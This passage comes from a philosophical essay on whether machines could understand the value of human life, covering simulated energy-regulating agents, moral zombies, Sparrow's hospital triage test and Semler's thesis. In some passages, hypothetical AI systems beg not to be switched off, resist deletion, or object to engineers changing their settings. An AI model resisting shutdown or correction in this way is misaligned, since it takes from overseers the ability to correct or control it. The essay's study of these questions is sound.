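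The same division appeared when the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five squares, and again in an open field where both agents could move. In the field, accidents occasionally left an agent unable to move until the other fed it. An agent that let its companion starve might therefore have no one to feed it after an accident of its own, yet agents that regulated only themselves did not learn to help.

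In the 2025 version, the Possessor could no longer read the Partner's energy directly. Instead, each agent displayed an "expression", a set of five numbers that a fixed formula, the same for both, produced from its energy. The Possessor learned to work out its own energy from its own expression, and then applied what it had learned to the Partner's. Yoshida and Man report how many steps both agents survived in the row of squares, with 95% confidence intervals:

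| What the Possessor did with its reading of the Partner | After learning to read expressions | Without learning to read them |
|---|---|---|
| Observed it only | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupled it to its own drive | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Did both | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

An agent in this world loses 0.003 units of energy per step and dies at −1, so a Partner that started at zero and never ate would last about 333 steps. The Possessor that only observed did little better. The coupled agents survived surprisingly long even without learning to read expressions, a result that Yoshida and Man say needs further study.

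These results bear on the claim by Skerker and colleagues that people project onto others the value they feel in their own existence. The observing Possessor inferred the Partner's need from its own case, which is a crude form of projection, and still let the Partner starve. But the design made this outcome almost inevitable. The Possessor's reward did not include the Partner's condition, and Yoshida and Man's analysis of the food-sharing world shows that eating is always best for a Possessor that regulates only itself.

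The agents also had little stake in staying alive. A Partner's starvation ended the run for both, so a Possessor that only ate was also ending its own run. But its reward depended on changes in energy, not on how long it lasted. When a run ended, the same network began another and kept what it had learned, whereas an organism cannot learn from its own death.

### From one's own stake to someone else's

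Self-maintenance by itself produces self-interest. A tiger that must eat has a reason to kill a deer but need not see any reason to spare it. Jonas himself names other living things as the most prominent external cause of death.

Coupling makes an agent help only because another's need has become part of its own discomfort. A person who gives money to a beggar just to stop feeling upset could get the same relief by crossing the street. But the soldier still has a reason to spare a surrendering man after he stops feeling upset. In the simulations, whether the Possessor helps the Partner also depends on a weight, which the researchers set at 0.5. A weight of zero would make the Possessor indifferent to the Partner, and a negative weight would reward it for the Partner's hunger, even though its own need for energy would be the same.

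If the Possessor's drive were deleted from the formula and only the Partner's remained, the Possessor would have no needs of its own, but it would do well to pass food at every step. An enactivist would say that this agent does not care about the Partner and merely does what its designers want. Yet designers also decided what counted as a good energy level for the self-regulating agents, and organisms did not choose their needs either. The enactivist can still point out that an organism ceases to exist when it fails to meet its needs. This may explain why an organism really has needs, but it does not explain how one organism comes to understand another's.

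A defender of the view can reply that having something at stake is necessary for understanding the value of life, but not sufficient. Jonas's ethics fits this reply. *The Dialectical Dynamic of Life's Self-Preservation in Hans Jonas' Philosophical Biology* (Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux, 2020) describes him as an advocate of conservation, for whom care for humanity's future must include care for all of nature. In his view, every organism clings to life, but only human beings can take on this responsibility. Skerker and colleagues hold that an agent must value its own life before it can value anyone else's. The defender can give a reason that their paper lacks, which is that an agent without a life to lose could not value anything. But the example of the creature that cannot die and can still be burned counts against that reason too.

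Functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, would add that a simulated need may be a real one. The dispute is over whether a simulated need is like a simulated storm, which makes nobody wet, or like a simulated calculation, which still gives the right answer. Suppose a need is a condition that a system must correct to continue, and that it acts to correct. A program could have a need in this sense if the computer would permanently delete it when its energy count reached −1. Resisting deletion would not be enough to show that an agent had such a need, since one built on a language model might resist only by imitating what people write.

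Froese expects functionalists to be dissatisfied and thinks no functionalist solution is coming. He may be right that needs are not computations. But the irreplaceability he stresses could also belong to a program with no copy. A robot that must repair its own body is a harder case for his view, because its body is not simulated.

Giving an armed robot a stake in its own survival could also make it more dangerous. Heyns argued in favour of robots that, without an instinct for survival, they could risk waiting before firing. A robot that had to protect itself might shoot the man with raised hands for the same reason a frightened soldier would.

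## The view that moral understanding needs feeling or a shared human life

Some philosophers think an agent can understand why it is wrong to harm someone only if it can feel something itself. They think the capacity to be hurt is what matters, and even a creature that could not die could have it. Others, influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein, put less weight on private feeling. They think people grasp the value of a life through the grief, sympathy and remorse that arise between beings with bodies, faces and histories. Both groups deny that present machines understand the value of life. If a machine could feel pain, the first group would have to reconsider, but the second would still ask whether anyone could take its pain seriously.

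### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is a being that behaves like a human but feels nothing. *Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) applies this idea to ethics. Véliz accepts that such a "moral zombie" is conceivable but denies that it could be a moral agent. She thinks that algorithms, which duplicate only some of what people do, could not be moral agents either.

Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. If it has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it moved for the reason the woman gave. Similarly, she argues that a robot offering to carry someone's heavy shopping treats the person's struggle as an instruction and not a reason, because it has no idea what aching arms feel like. In her view, what engineers call the robot's values are only items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights.

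Véliz thinks the zombie lacks knowledge, because an agent must have experienced pain to understand what it means to inflict it. Véliz also thinks it lacks motivation, because, as David Hume argued, beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally, so an agent also needs sentiments. The point about motivation is weaker. Even if Hume was right that something besides belief must move an agent, it does not follow that the agent must feel it. The Possessor in Yoshida and Man's simulations passed food because its drive included the Partner's hunger, presumably without feeling anything. Véliz replies to a similar objection that a machine's "drives" are only a manner of speaking, since the machine does not feel pulled by them, but this assumes that the pull has to be felt, which is the point in dispute.

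Véliz also wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it. Yet people can talk a chatbot out of a bad plan, which at least looks like persuasion. Véliz could still deny that the chatbot responds to the reasons as reasons, but then her claim again depends on whether it feels anything.

Véliz also argues from behaviour. A programmer who wants a machine to avoid causing suffering might tell it not to make people cry, but a nurse who vaccinates a child may make the child cry and still do the right thing. The programmer can add an exception for vaccinations, but Véliz expects the machine will sooner or later meet a case that nobody listed. This may be a good prediction about machines that follow lists, but it does not apply to the moral zombie, which by definition behaves as well as a human being in every case.

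Véliz worries most that people who treat algorithms as moral agents will excuse their designers and owners. That is a good reason to hold them responsible, but it isn't evidence about what an algorithm understands. Barrow (2022), in *Moral Zombies*, a summary of Véliz's paper, raises a different practical worry, that nobody can check from outside whether something is sentient. Véliz puts the burden of proof on those who think that algorithms feel, because nobody can prove that rocks don't feel either. Barrow answers that rocks, unlike algorithms, do not act on the world independently of people, so a mistake about algorithms would matter more.

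### From pain to death

Véliz requires an agent to have felt some pain or pleasure of its own, but not every kind. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, and someone who has never been poor can imagine extreme poverty by drawing on other suffering. This makes her claim more plausible than it first appears. A dentist who has never had a toothache is not a counterexample, because he has presumably burned a finger or twisted an ankle.

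Her examples concern pain, but killing can be painless. A man shot in his sleep may feel nothing, but he still loses the rest of his life. People also can't learn what death is by experiencing it first. If the infantryman understands what he would take from the man in the trench, he must have worked it out from other things, such as the death of a friend or the thought of pleasures he would hate to lose.

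An agent that could not die might have the same kinds of experience to draw on. The sentient machine that engineers restore from a copy whenever something destroys it might look after an old woman and enjoy her company. If it found her dead one morning, and nobody could restore her, it would know what it is for something good to end for ever, although nothing like that could happen to the machine itself. Véliz does not discuss such a case, but if a man can understand the pain of childbirth by extension, this machine might understand killing by extension too.

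Skerker and colleagues could object that losing a companion is much further from dying than toothache is from childbirth, since toothache and childbirth both hurt, whereas someone who loses a companion goes on living. Véliz agrees that people understand each other better when their experiences are similar. But the infantryman has not experienced his own death either. At most he expects and perhaps dreads it, so the objection works only if this dread is necessary. Véliz sets a lower standard, on which a sense of what pleasure and pain are like is enough to act as a competent moral agent. On her account, being mortal might improve an agent's understanding of killing, as having given birth might improve a midwife's understanding of labour, but an agent could be competent without being mortal.

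That standard may be too low, since a cat feels pleasure and pain but does not understand that killing is wrong. Véliz is more careful elsewhere in the paper, where she replies to an objection about psychopaths by saying that sentience is necessary but not sufficient, and that an agent may also need moral emotions such as compassion and guilt.

### Moral emotions and moral judgement

Raffaele Rodogno, who wrote the chapter "Robots and the Limits of Morality" in *Social Robots*, holds that understanding wrongness requires moral emotions. A comparison with humour makes this plausible. A man who had never been amused could learn which jokes make audiences laugh, and might even write a few, but he would be missing something about what it is for a joke to be funny. Similarly, a machine that had never felt guilt or indignation might predict which killings people condemn without understanding their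 wrongness. *The heart of an AI* similarly assumes that AI cannot develop a moral sense because it lacks emotions such as sympathy, but limits this claim to AI "at the moment".

The comparison with humour fails because moral reasons have authority whatever anyone feels. Shooting a man who has surrendered would be wrong even if nobody felt anything about it, whereas a joke that could never amuse anyone is not funny. If the reason to spare him does not depend on anyone's feelings, further argument is needed to show that understanding the reason depends on them. One could reply that emotions detect wrongness without creating it, as eyes detect light. But cameras also detect light, so an agent without emotions might detect wrongness in some other way.

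Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, two of whom later made the mortality argument, argue in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015) that nobody can reduce morality to a code that a computer could apply without judgement. They cite John Stuart Mill, who thought human affairs too complicated for rules without exceptions, and W. D. Ross, who held that a person with conflicting duties can only study the situation until he forms a considered opinion about which matters more. They point out that even philosophers who believe in moral principles agree that applying them takes sensitivity and imagination. A soldier might have a rule to spare anyone who surrenders, but the rule may not settle what he should do when a man raises his hands while the comrade beside him keeps firing.

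If morality cannot be written down, that would be a serious problem for a weapon that followed a list of moral rules, but it is less clearly a problem for a machine that learns from examples. Such a machine runs on exact mathematical instructions, but these are not moral rules, just as the chemistry of a brain is not a moral code. The machine might therefore still learn to judge well.

In a second argument, Purves and colleagues say that even a machine that always chose correctly would not act for the right reasons. On one account, treating a fact as a reason requires an attitude much like a belief, and on another the fact must strike the agent as salient. They think that AI can have neither attitude, but Semler disputes this. This argument depends on whether a machine has the right kind of mind, rather than on whether rules can capture morality. The paper on mortality can be read as a later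 attempt to say what such a mind would have to experience.

### The hospital and the computer

Robert Sparrow begins with how people respond to a death. In *The Turing Triage Test* (2004), he imagines a hospital after a fire has cut off most of its power. Two patients are on life support, and soon there will be enough electricity for only one. The senior medical officer must choose which one to save, or both will die. Whichever she chooses, the other patient's death may trouble her for years.

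Later that day she faces another choice. The hospital has a diagnostic computer that reasons, learns and talks so well that callers mistake it for a human being. Its batteries are failing, and it has begun to draw on the power that keeps the surviving patient alive. If she switches it off, its circuits will fuse and it will never work again. The computer begs her not to. Sparrow stipulates that the hospital can treat its patients without it, so she has only the patient and the computer to consider.

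A machine passes the test if choosing between it and the patient is about as hard a moral dilemma as choosing between the two patients. If it passes, it must sometimes be reasonable to save the machine and let the patient die.

Many philosophers think that certain capacities make someone a person, including feeling, reasoning, awareness of oneself over time and the pursuit of projects. Sparrow argues that a sufficiently advanced machine would count as a person on that theory. Its successors might remember more, plan further ahead and have more pain receptors than any human being, so the officer choosing between the machine and a human being would always have to save the machine. He thinks this result is absurd and counts against the theory. Someone who accepted the result would have no reason to give up the theory, so Sparrow needs another account of what a person is.

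Sparrow draws on the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita, who holds that remorse is directed at the person one has wronged rather than at the rule one has broken. If the infantryman had shot the surrendering man, he might see the man's face in his dreams. If he regretted only breaking the law of armed conflict, he would not have understood what he had done. Grief and pity are also responses to a particular person. The officer's second choice is a real dilemma only if it makes sense for the memory of the computer to haunt her, or for somebody to mourn it. Sparrow thinks it does not, because nobody can seriously believe that a machine has an inner life.

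To explain why, he describes a machine that looks like a filing cabinet with lights on the front. Its engineer says which patterns of light mean pain and which mean happiness, and people treat the machine accordingly. Then she comes back and says she consulted the wrong manual. Sparrow argues that after this, nothing in the machine's behaviour or structure can settle what it feels, or whether it feels anything. People do not have this doubt about each other. When a man burns himself, they see that he is in pain without having to infer it. The philosopher Peter Winch, following Wittgenstein, called this basic response "an attitude towards a soul". An android with a lifelike face might provoke it for a while, but Sparrow thinks that anyone who learned what the android was would begin to doubt again.

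The example of the wrong manual cannot prove so much. Suppose a paralysed woman can communicate only by blinking, and her nurse discovers that he has been reading her code backwards. He would be horrified at having misunderstood her, but he would not wonder whether she felt anything. Sparrow could reply that the nurse already knows how to respond to a human being. But then the nurse's freedom from doubt does not depend on her having an expressive face. The patient on life support may likewise be unable to move or speak, even as the computer pleads for its existence.

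The android seems to be ruled out because somebody designed it. In a note about AIs made of organic material, Sparrow says his verdict would depend partly on whether they were individuals with unique histories or replaceable manufactured units. This is close to Froese's concern with irreplaceability and open to the same reply, that a machine might have no copy.

### A decision of one's own

The hospital case is about whether people could value a machine's existence as they value a human life. It does not directly show whether a machine could understand the value of a human life, since people grieve for newborn babies, who do not understand that value.

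Sparrow (2012), in *Can machines be people?*, connects the two questions through punishment. A moral agent must be responsible for what it does, and he argues that we can hold a machine responsible only if we can punish it. We can punish it only if unjust punishment would wrong it, as in the extreme case of executing an innocent machine. So if destroying a machine wrongs nobody, no machine is a moral agent. But this argument is about responsibility, so someone could accept it and still think that a machine nobody could punish might understand what killing is.

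Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues more directly, again drawing on Gaita. Adam's father is in a coma. The doctors can probably keep him alive for another ten years in poorer health, or they can let him die and use his organs to save three people. Unsure what to do, Adam asks a phone app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists. He follows its advice and sleeps well. Brian sensibly uses an app to calculate the cost of a mortgage, but Sparrow's point is that Adam has been shallow about a decision that called for serious thought.

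Sparrow's explanation is that anyone could do Brian's sum for him, but nobody can make Adam's decision for him. If Adam later feels remorse, it will be for what he did, and having had the best app will not comfort him. Good advice on such a matter also depends on who gives it. The same sentence may be profound from a woman who has made a similar decision about her own father, and banal when printed on a tea towel. A machine has not lived such a life, and it has no face or voice to show that it means what it says. Sparrow also thinks a machine's own decisions are not personal in the way Adam's is, because he cannot make sense of the idea that guilt might blight a machine's life or forgiveness transform it.

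In *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, Gogoshin (2023) changes the example so that an AI called Hal has spent enough time with Adam to predict most of his choices. Adam has thought hard, cannot decide and is running out of time, so he asks Hal which choice fits his values and his father's. Gogoshin sees nothing to criticise in this, and Adam remains responsible. The comparison suggests that the original Adam's fault was his failure to think. He would have been just as shallow if he had done whatever a committee of living ethicists told him. Gogoshin acknowledges that giving good advice would not make Hal a moral agent, since Hal may have no values of its own.

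Cora Diamond, whose work on the treatment of animals Sparrow cites alongside Gaita's, emphasises the bodily vulnerability that people share with other animals. A woman who kneels beside a dying horse may be moved because it is a living body that can suffer and die, as hers can. She need not suppose that the horse has projects or knows it is dying. Mortality has a different role here than it has for Skerker and colleagues, because the woman responds to a condition she shares with the horse rather than projecting anything onto it. A machine that knew every statistic about gunshot wounds would not share that condition. Yet the sentient machine that lost the old woman might also be moved by the horse, so showing that only a fellow mortal can respond in this way would take a further argument.

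### Whether remorse is part of understanding

The infantryman who holds fire has done nothing that calls for remorse, so if he understands the value of the other man's life, he does so without feeling remorse. Sparrow can accept this because he requires only that remorse be imaginable. An officer who could not imagine feeling remorse over the two patients would show that she had not grasped what kind of choice she faced.

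That is a fair judgement about a human officer, but her remorse might only be a sign of her understanding, as a fever is a sign of infection. A patient whose body cannot produce a fever may still be infected. Gogoshin suggests that a machine might detect what is morally significant, and be moved by it, without being able to feel or express remorse. Even if human moral knowledge is rooted in empathy, it does not follow that a machine's must be.

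Gaita would reply that the feeling and the understanding cannot be separated so neatly. Tiredness can cause a mistake in arithmetic, but the mistake itself is a wrong number. Sparrow, following Gaita, counts being glib or sentimental about a death as itself a way of getting the matter wrong. If a killer calmly agreed that he had ended the only life his victim had, and felt nothing, most people would doubt that he had taken in what he was saying. But, as with the sociopath, he may understand perfectly well and not care, which is what those who think that reasoning is enough would say.

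### What people can imagine feeling

People's feelings about machines are also less settled than the hospital case assumes. *Why Care About Robots?* (Coeckelbergh, 2018) starts from the fact that people can empathise with robots and sense that something might be wrong with "abusing" them. If robots lived in people's homes for decades, mourning one might come to seem normal, and an argument based on what people find unthinkable would lose its support.

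Sparrow doubts that people who say such things about robots mean them. He asks whether they would bury a robot and mark its grave, or seek comfort from friends after "killing" one. Even if some did, he says, only the responses of reasonable people would count, just as a report of canals on Mars counts for little if the observer had a poor telescope. But he admits that asking whether it is reasonable to care about a machine's "death" is the same as asking whether the machine has moral standing, so the test cannot settle the question by itself. It does show that anyone who believes a machine can be a person must accept that a doctor might reasonably let a patient die to save such a machine.

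A reluctance to mourn machines could also be a prejudice. Sparrow himself cites slavery as proof that a majority can be wrong about ethics. In his 2012 chapter he answers that moral standing does not depend on whether people recognise it, but that people can only judge with the concepts they have. He leaves open whether machines could have a moral standing that humans could never recognise. If they could, a machine's failure in the hospital case might come from the limits of human concepts rather than from the lack of an inner life.

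Sparrow also considers what would follow if people came to recognize a machine, through its bodily expressions and its place in their daily lives, as a being that could feel remorse. He suspects that it would then be unclear whether it was a machine at all. But if "machine" excludes anything that meets his conditions, the claim that machines cannot be moral still allows for an artificial agent that understands the value of human life, though people would have to call it something other than a machine.

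## The views that reasoning is enough, and that no understanding is needed

Immanuel Kant gave the best-known version of the view that reason alone can grasp morality. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argued that the moral law binds all rational beings because they are rational. The command not to lie, for instance, does not apply only to humans. Kant was willing to bet that some other planet had inhabitants, and if they could reason, the same law would bind them, however long they lived and whatever they felt.

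Kant called moral commands categorical, meaning that they hold whatever a person wants. Skerker and colleagues doubt that a machine could recognise this authority. Kant thought a rational being could recognise it by asking whether everyone could act on the principle it is about to act on, and an immortal being could ask that too.

Kant also distinguished price from dignity. Anything with a price can be replaced by something of equal value, but a person has dignity and cannot be replaced, so nobody may treat a person merely as a means. Others must respect a person's dignity regardless of what life means to that person. A reasoner might therefore grasp dignity without knowing what it is like to want to live.

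Kant gave feeling a role in human morality. He wrote that a person with no moral feeling at all would be morally dead. This sounds close to Véliz's view that an agent without sentience cannot be moral. But Kant thought that reason produces the feeling of respect for the moral law in creatures who are tempted to break it, and that a perfect being would not have this feeling. In his view, feeling helps explain how the law moves human beings, but a rational being does not need it to know what the law requires.

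Kant would probably still have rejected a moral machine, because he would have thought that a computer was not free. He mocked accounts of freedom on which a turnspit, a device for roasting meat, would be free because it moves by itself once wound up. The same objection would apply to a computer that was mortal and felt pain.

### Six abilities and a surgeon

Hills's six abilities offer a way to test moral understanding that, like Kant's view, does not mention feeling. Suppose a surgeon has five patients who will die without transplants. A sixth has come in for a minor operation, and his organs would save them all. Almost everyone agrees that the surgeon must not kill him. Suppose, with Kant, that this is because she would be using him merely as a means, without his consent. Someone who understands why the killing is wrong can then do the following:

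| Ability | In the surgeon's case |
|---|---|
| Follow another person's explanation | Hear that the man's body is not a store of parts for other people, and see how this counts against killing him |
| Explain it in their own words | Say, for example, that needing his heart does not make it theirs |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Learn only that a plan would use a man merely as a means, and conclude that it is probably wrong |
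| Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason | Learn that a doctor plans to take one kidney from a sedated man who has not agreed, and conclude that this is wrong too |
| Give the reason for the conclusion | Learn that killing the man is wrong, and say why |
| Give a similar reason for a similar conclusion | Learn that taking the kidney is wrong, and say why, without claiming that the man would die |

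An agent that had only memorised "surgeons must not kill patients" would get the original case right, but the rule would not cover the kidney case, because that patient survives. If it had instead memorised "surgeons must not remove organs", it would get both cases right, but would also forbid a transplant from a dead man who had agreed to be a donor.

The test assumes that the examiner knows the right explanation. Some people would say the killing is wrong because patients would stop going to hospital if surgeons did such things. This explanation leaves out the value of the man's life, and it would not apply if the surgeon could keep the killing secret. An examiner who accepted it might credit an agent with moral understanding even though the agent had never considered the man's life. Anyone who uses the test to find out whether a machine understands the value of life must therefore first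 decide that this value is part of the right explanation.

The test may also be too hard for some people. Suppose a nurse refuses to assist the surgeon but can only say, "You can't do that to him." Paulina Sliwa, whom Semler discusses, objects that Hills's account confuses moral understanding with the ability to put it into words. For Sliwa, moral understanding is knowing right from wrong, and emotional experience is one of several ways to gain it. Semler replies that if there are several ways, an agent without emotions could use another.

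### Building a moral agent that feels nothing

Semler developed this argument at Oxford in a doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), supervised by Véliz and Hills. Semler imagines that philosophers are helping engineers build a robot that is a moral agent, but nobody can make it conscious. Semler asks whether the lack of consciousness would prevent the robot from having any of four capacities that a moral agent needs: action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding.

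To act intentionally, the robot would need beliefs, desires and intentions. Desires need not come with any particular feeling. Thea, for example, may want a marker to write on a whiteboard because she wants to share what she knows, without feeling any longing for either. Some philosophers define desire by pleasure, but Semler replies that any pleasure we get from having what we want is an effect of satisfying the desire, not the desire itself. Similarly, an intention can be a plan that involves no feeling.

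However, Thea is conscious, and she might be annoyed to find the marker missing. Her case shows that someone can have a desire without feeling it at the time, but not that a being that never felt anything could have desires. To support that further claim, Semler relies on the popular theory that a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action. The robot could have desires on that theory, but people who think wanting is ultimately a matter of feeling will reject the theory.

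The second capacity is having moral concepts. For Semler, a program can use a moral word correctly without having the concept. An agent that can think "dogs are cute" and "cats are scary" should also be able to think "cats are cute", and a moral agent would need to be at least as flexible with "wrong". But people can have a concept without the experience that usually goes with it, as someone who has never touched sandpaper can know what sandpaper is.

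Rodogno holds that nobody can fully grasp wrongness without moral emotions. He compares someone who lacks them to a blind woman with a device that measures the frequency of light. She could draw most of the conclusions about colour that sighted people draw, but he thinks she could not grasp why a colour is calming or cheerful. Semler replies that she could learn that blue calms people, and might guess that red suggests anger because fire and blood are red. It would also be strange to say that she has no concept of red at all. That seems right, though she depends on sighted people for most of what she knows about colour. A machine without emotions might similarly depend on human beings for what it knows about wrongness.

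Semler thinks that to respond to moral reasons, an agent must notice what is morally relevant, treat it as a reason and adjust its decisions accordingly. For example, someone dividing money between two people should decide differently if she learns that one has stolen from the other. Véliz thinks that an agent must also feel the pull of a reason. Semler answers that if a woman made a long series of sensible and flexible moral decisions, and we then discovered that she had felt nothing while making them, we would not conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons. Feelings can also mislead, as when fear makes a soldier shoot too soon.

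Purves and colleagues argue that nobody can reduce morality to a code of rules. Semler replies that this is a problem with one way of programming machines and has nothing to do with consciousness. A conscious clerk who followed a moral rulebook would have the same trouble with cases the rulebook did not cover.

### Pain without the feeling of pain

Pain is a harder case for Semler than sandpaper, because pain is itself a feeling. Semler distinguishes a first-personal concept of pain, which includes knowing how pain feels, from a third-personal concept, which people use to think about someone else's pain. A robot that had never felt pain could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler thinks this knowledge is enough for the robot to know its obligations and how to meet them.

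Knowing that pain is bad is different from understanding why. The obvious explanation is that pain feels awful, which is the one fact about pain that the robot knows only from what others say. The robot could pass Hills's test by saying "burning him is wrong because it hurts" and working out that scalding him is wrong for the same reason. But Véliz could reply that the robot does not know what it means by "hurts", and so has learned to give the right explanation without grasping it.

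Semler answers with cases in which people understand suffering they have not experienced. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why being one matters morally. People understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they cannot imagine what its suffering is like. Semler cites the philosopher Lidal Dror, who argues that what matters is that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, rather than exactly how it feels.

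In all these cases, the people who understand have felt something themselves. They may not know what an octopus feels, but they assume that it is unpleasant, and they know what unpleasantness is. Véliz requires no more experience than this. Semler considers this reply and answers that a little experience gives little understanding. A woman who has sometimes been sad cannot therefore claim to understand severe depression, and a depressed friend might resent it if she did. But this shows only that a little sadness is not enough to understand depression, and it might still be necessary.

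Semler concedes that no existing thing has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that something could is partly speculative. Semler more cautiously concludes that anyone who thinks consciousness is necessary must explain why moral knowledge without it is not enough, and why slight acquaintance with pain would make the difference. The awfulness of pain offers at least the beginning of an answer to both questions. If pain is bad because of how it feels, then feeling even a little of it acquaints someone with what makes it bad, in a way that only reading about it does not.

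### Whether the reply extends to death

Semler does not discuss mortality, but Semler's reply about pain might extend to it. A machine that could not die might still know that death ends everything a person could do or enjoy, that most people dread it, and that they make wills and say goodbye because of it. This would be a third-personal concept of death, and Skerker and colleagues would say that it lacks the felt sense that one will die oneself.

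The reply works better for death than for pain. People who have felt pain know something about it that the machine does not, but nobody alive knows what it is like to be dead. The case of the man shot in his sleep also shows that the badness of death does not depend on how it feels. An agent could list what he has lost, such as his daughter's wedding and the house he was building, without having dreaded its own death.

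Dread is an unreliable guide to how much these losses matter, though it may reveal this to many people. At twenty, a man may be terrified of dying, and at eighty he may be calm about it, but neither feeling measures what his death would take from him.

Feeling still matters in another way. The wedding would have been good for the man partly because he would have enjoyed it. If the machine has never enjoyed anything, it may not understand what was good about the years he lost, so the problem about pain also applies to pleasure. But even an immortal creature could experience pleasure. If Semler's reply fails for this reason, that supports Véliz rather than Skerker and colleagues.

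### Empathy, motivation and "genuine" agency

Elisa Aaltola, whom Semler cites, argues that moral agency requires affective empathy (sharing another person's feelings), as distinct from cognitive empathy (representing their state of mind). Her reason is that psychopaths can read other people but do not share their feelings, whereas autistic people, on her account, have the opposite pattern. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or may fall short of moral agency because they are poor at governing themselves rationally. An agent with cognitive empathy alone could identify every morally relevant fact about how other people feel, yet might do nothing about those facts, like the agent in Yoshida and Man's simulations that only observed its hungry partner. A lack of motivation could explain this inaction as well as a lack of understanding could.

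People often help because it feels good or because they would feel guilty otherwise, but Semler points out that most philosophers reject the theory that people act only for their own pleasure. If someone can do the right thing because it is right, however it makes them feel, then motivation need not come from feeling. A machine without consciousness could want other people to be well off. Semler adds that it might have more desires about others than about itself, because satisfying desires about itself would bring it no enjoyment. This contradicts the claim by Skerker and colleagues that an agent must value its own life before it can value anyone else's.

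Critics may still feel that the robot is not truly a moral agent. Semler suspects they think only conscious, intentional actions count, and asks them to explain why. If they are right, much of what people do without thinking, such as braking for a pedestrian, may not count either. Critics could answer that the driver is at least capable of acting consciously. Semler admits that emotions such as resentment are central to some theories of responsibility, including P. F. Strawson's, and that people who hold these theories will not be convinced.

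Semler also accepts that the robot would differ from a human being in important ways. For example, praising it to make it happy would be pointless. In the thesis, Semler argues that the robot's lack of consciousness would bar it from some roles in the moral community even if it were fully responsible for its actions, and that existing AI systems, including language models, do not have the mental states that agency requires.

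Others doubt that a machine could do the reasoning at all. In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) bases an argument on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually finish. Passamonti imagines a military drone that has to check a possible action against all its earlier moral commitments. Since nobody can guarantee that the check will end, the drone might never decide, and Passamonti concludes that it is not a moral agent.

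Turing's result does not support such a strong conclusion. No general method can determine whether every program will finish, but programmers can prove that many particular programs do, and they can give a drone a time limit after which it must hold fire. People don't always reach a decision either. The surgeon might agonise until all five patients had died, and nobody would conclude that she was not a moral agent.

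### Passing the test without seeing the point

According to a stronger objection, a machine could pass all six of Hills's tests and still not grasp the authority of moral reasons. Imagine a hospital computer that gives "never use a patient merely as a means" an enormous weight in its calculations. It explains the surgeon's case well and gives the right answer about the kidney. Then an engineer lowers the weight, and the computer recommends killing the patient. It can still explain why people think the killing is wrong, but it now gives that reason about as much importance as the cost of the operating theatre. On this view, the computer never recognised anything more than the weight it had been given.

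Semler's example of acting for a moral reason raises this worry. In it, a robot believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and therefore helps. If the robot stopped wanting to do what is right, it might have no use for the moral reason, just as someone tired of chess has no use for the rule about bishops. Semler could reply that the desire explains only why the robot acts on the reason, and that the robot could still judge that the reason applied to it without the desire. People make this judgement when they know they ought to help but do not want to.

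Semler recognises that responding correctly to moral reasons does not always amount to understanding them, and mentions in a footnote a moral version of the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. In Searle's example, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by matching characters using an English rulebook. In the moral version, he responds to moral reasons but has no moral understanding. Semler uses Hills's six abilities to say what is missing. But explanations are also strings of words, so a large enough rulebook could presumably produce those too. Semler would then have to say either that the room understands or that the abilities must arise in the right way, for instance by working out the kidney case rather than looking it up.

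Recognising this authority might also require further abilities. An agent that recognised it would say that killing the patient would still be wrong if the hospital permitted it, if everyone approved, or if an engineer had changed the agent's settings. Before such a change, the agent would think the engineer was planning to make it worse. It would not object in the same way to a new chess rule about bishops. An engineer could test for these abilities, and a machine might pass.

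Skerker and colleagues could insist that even this machine was only processing inputs, but they would then need to say what a human being does beyond that. If the answer is that human beings feel the seriousness of killing, the disagreement is once again about feeling. If it is something that no behaviour or explanation could reveal, their only reason to attribute it to the infantryman rather than the machine is that he is human like them. The objection shows that Hills's six abilities may not be enough for moral understanding, but it gives no reason to think that mortality would supply what is missing.

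### Moral agency without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, go much further than Semler. They defend a "mind-less morality" in which a moral agent needs no mental states, free will or responsibility. Something is an agent if it has three features:

- Interactivity means that it changes its state in response to a stimulus.
- Autonomy means that it can change its state without a stimulus.
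- Adaptability means that it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether something has these features depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of properties that an observer chooses to describe. For example, an insulin pump might measure a diabetic's blood sugar and adjust the dose, change its settings by itself at night, and revise its dosing rule after a few weeks with the same patient. A doctor who looks only at readings and doses sees all three features, so at that level the pump is an agent. An engineer who reads the code may see one fixed program that updates stored numbers. At that level the rules never change, so the pump is not an agent.

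Being a moral agent also requires actions that can be good or evil. Floridi and Sanders set a threshold on the observed features and call an agent good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it. They think this definition is most useful for software, where the observations are numbers. Suppose the threshold for the pump is a blood sugar of 70 milligrams per decilitre, below which doctors consider it too low. The pump is good if blood sugar stays at or above 70 after every dose, and evil if it falls below 70 even once.

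This is a very harsh use of the word "evil". A pump that gave one wrong dose because a sensor had come loose would be evil, and so would a nurse who made one such mistake in thirty years. The verdict also depends on where somebody sets the threshold. If it were 60, a pump that had once let the level fall to 65 would be good, although its behaviour was the same. The method records whether an agent has kept to a standard, but somebody else has to know why the standard matters.

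Floridi and Sanders can accept this because they separate accountability from responsibility. According to *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), they call an agent accountable if it is the source of something that can be morally good or bad. To be responsible as well, the agent must have had the relevant intentions or other mental states. The pump could be accountable for a patient's death without being to blame for it. People would respond by reprogramming it or taking it out of use, and would not have to keep looking for a guilty human when there was none.

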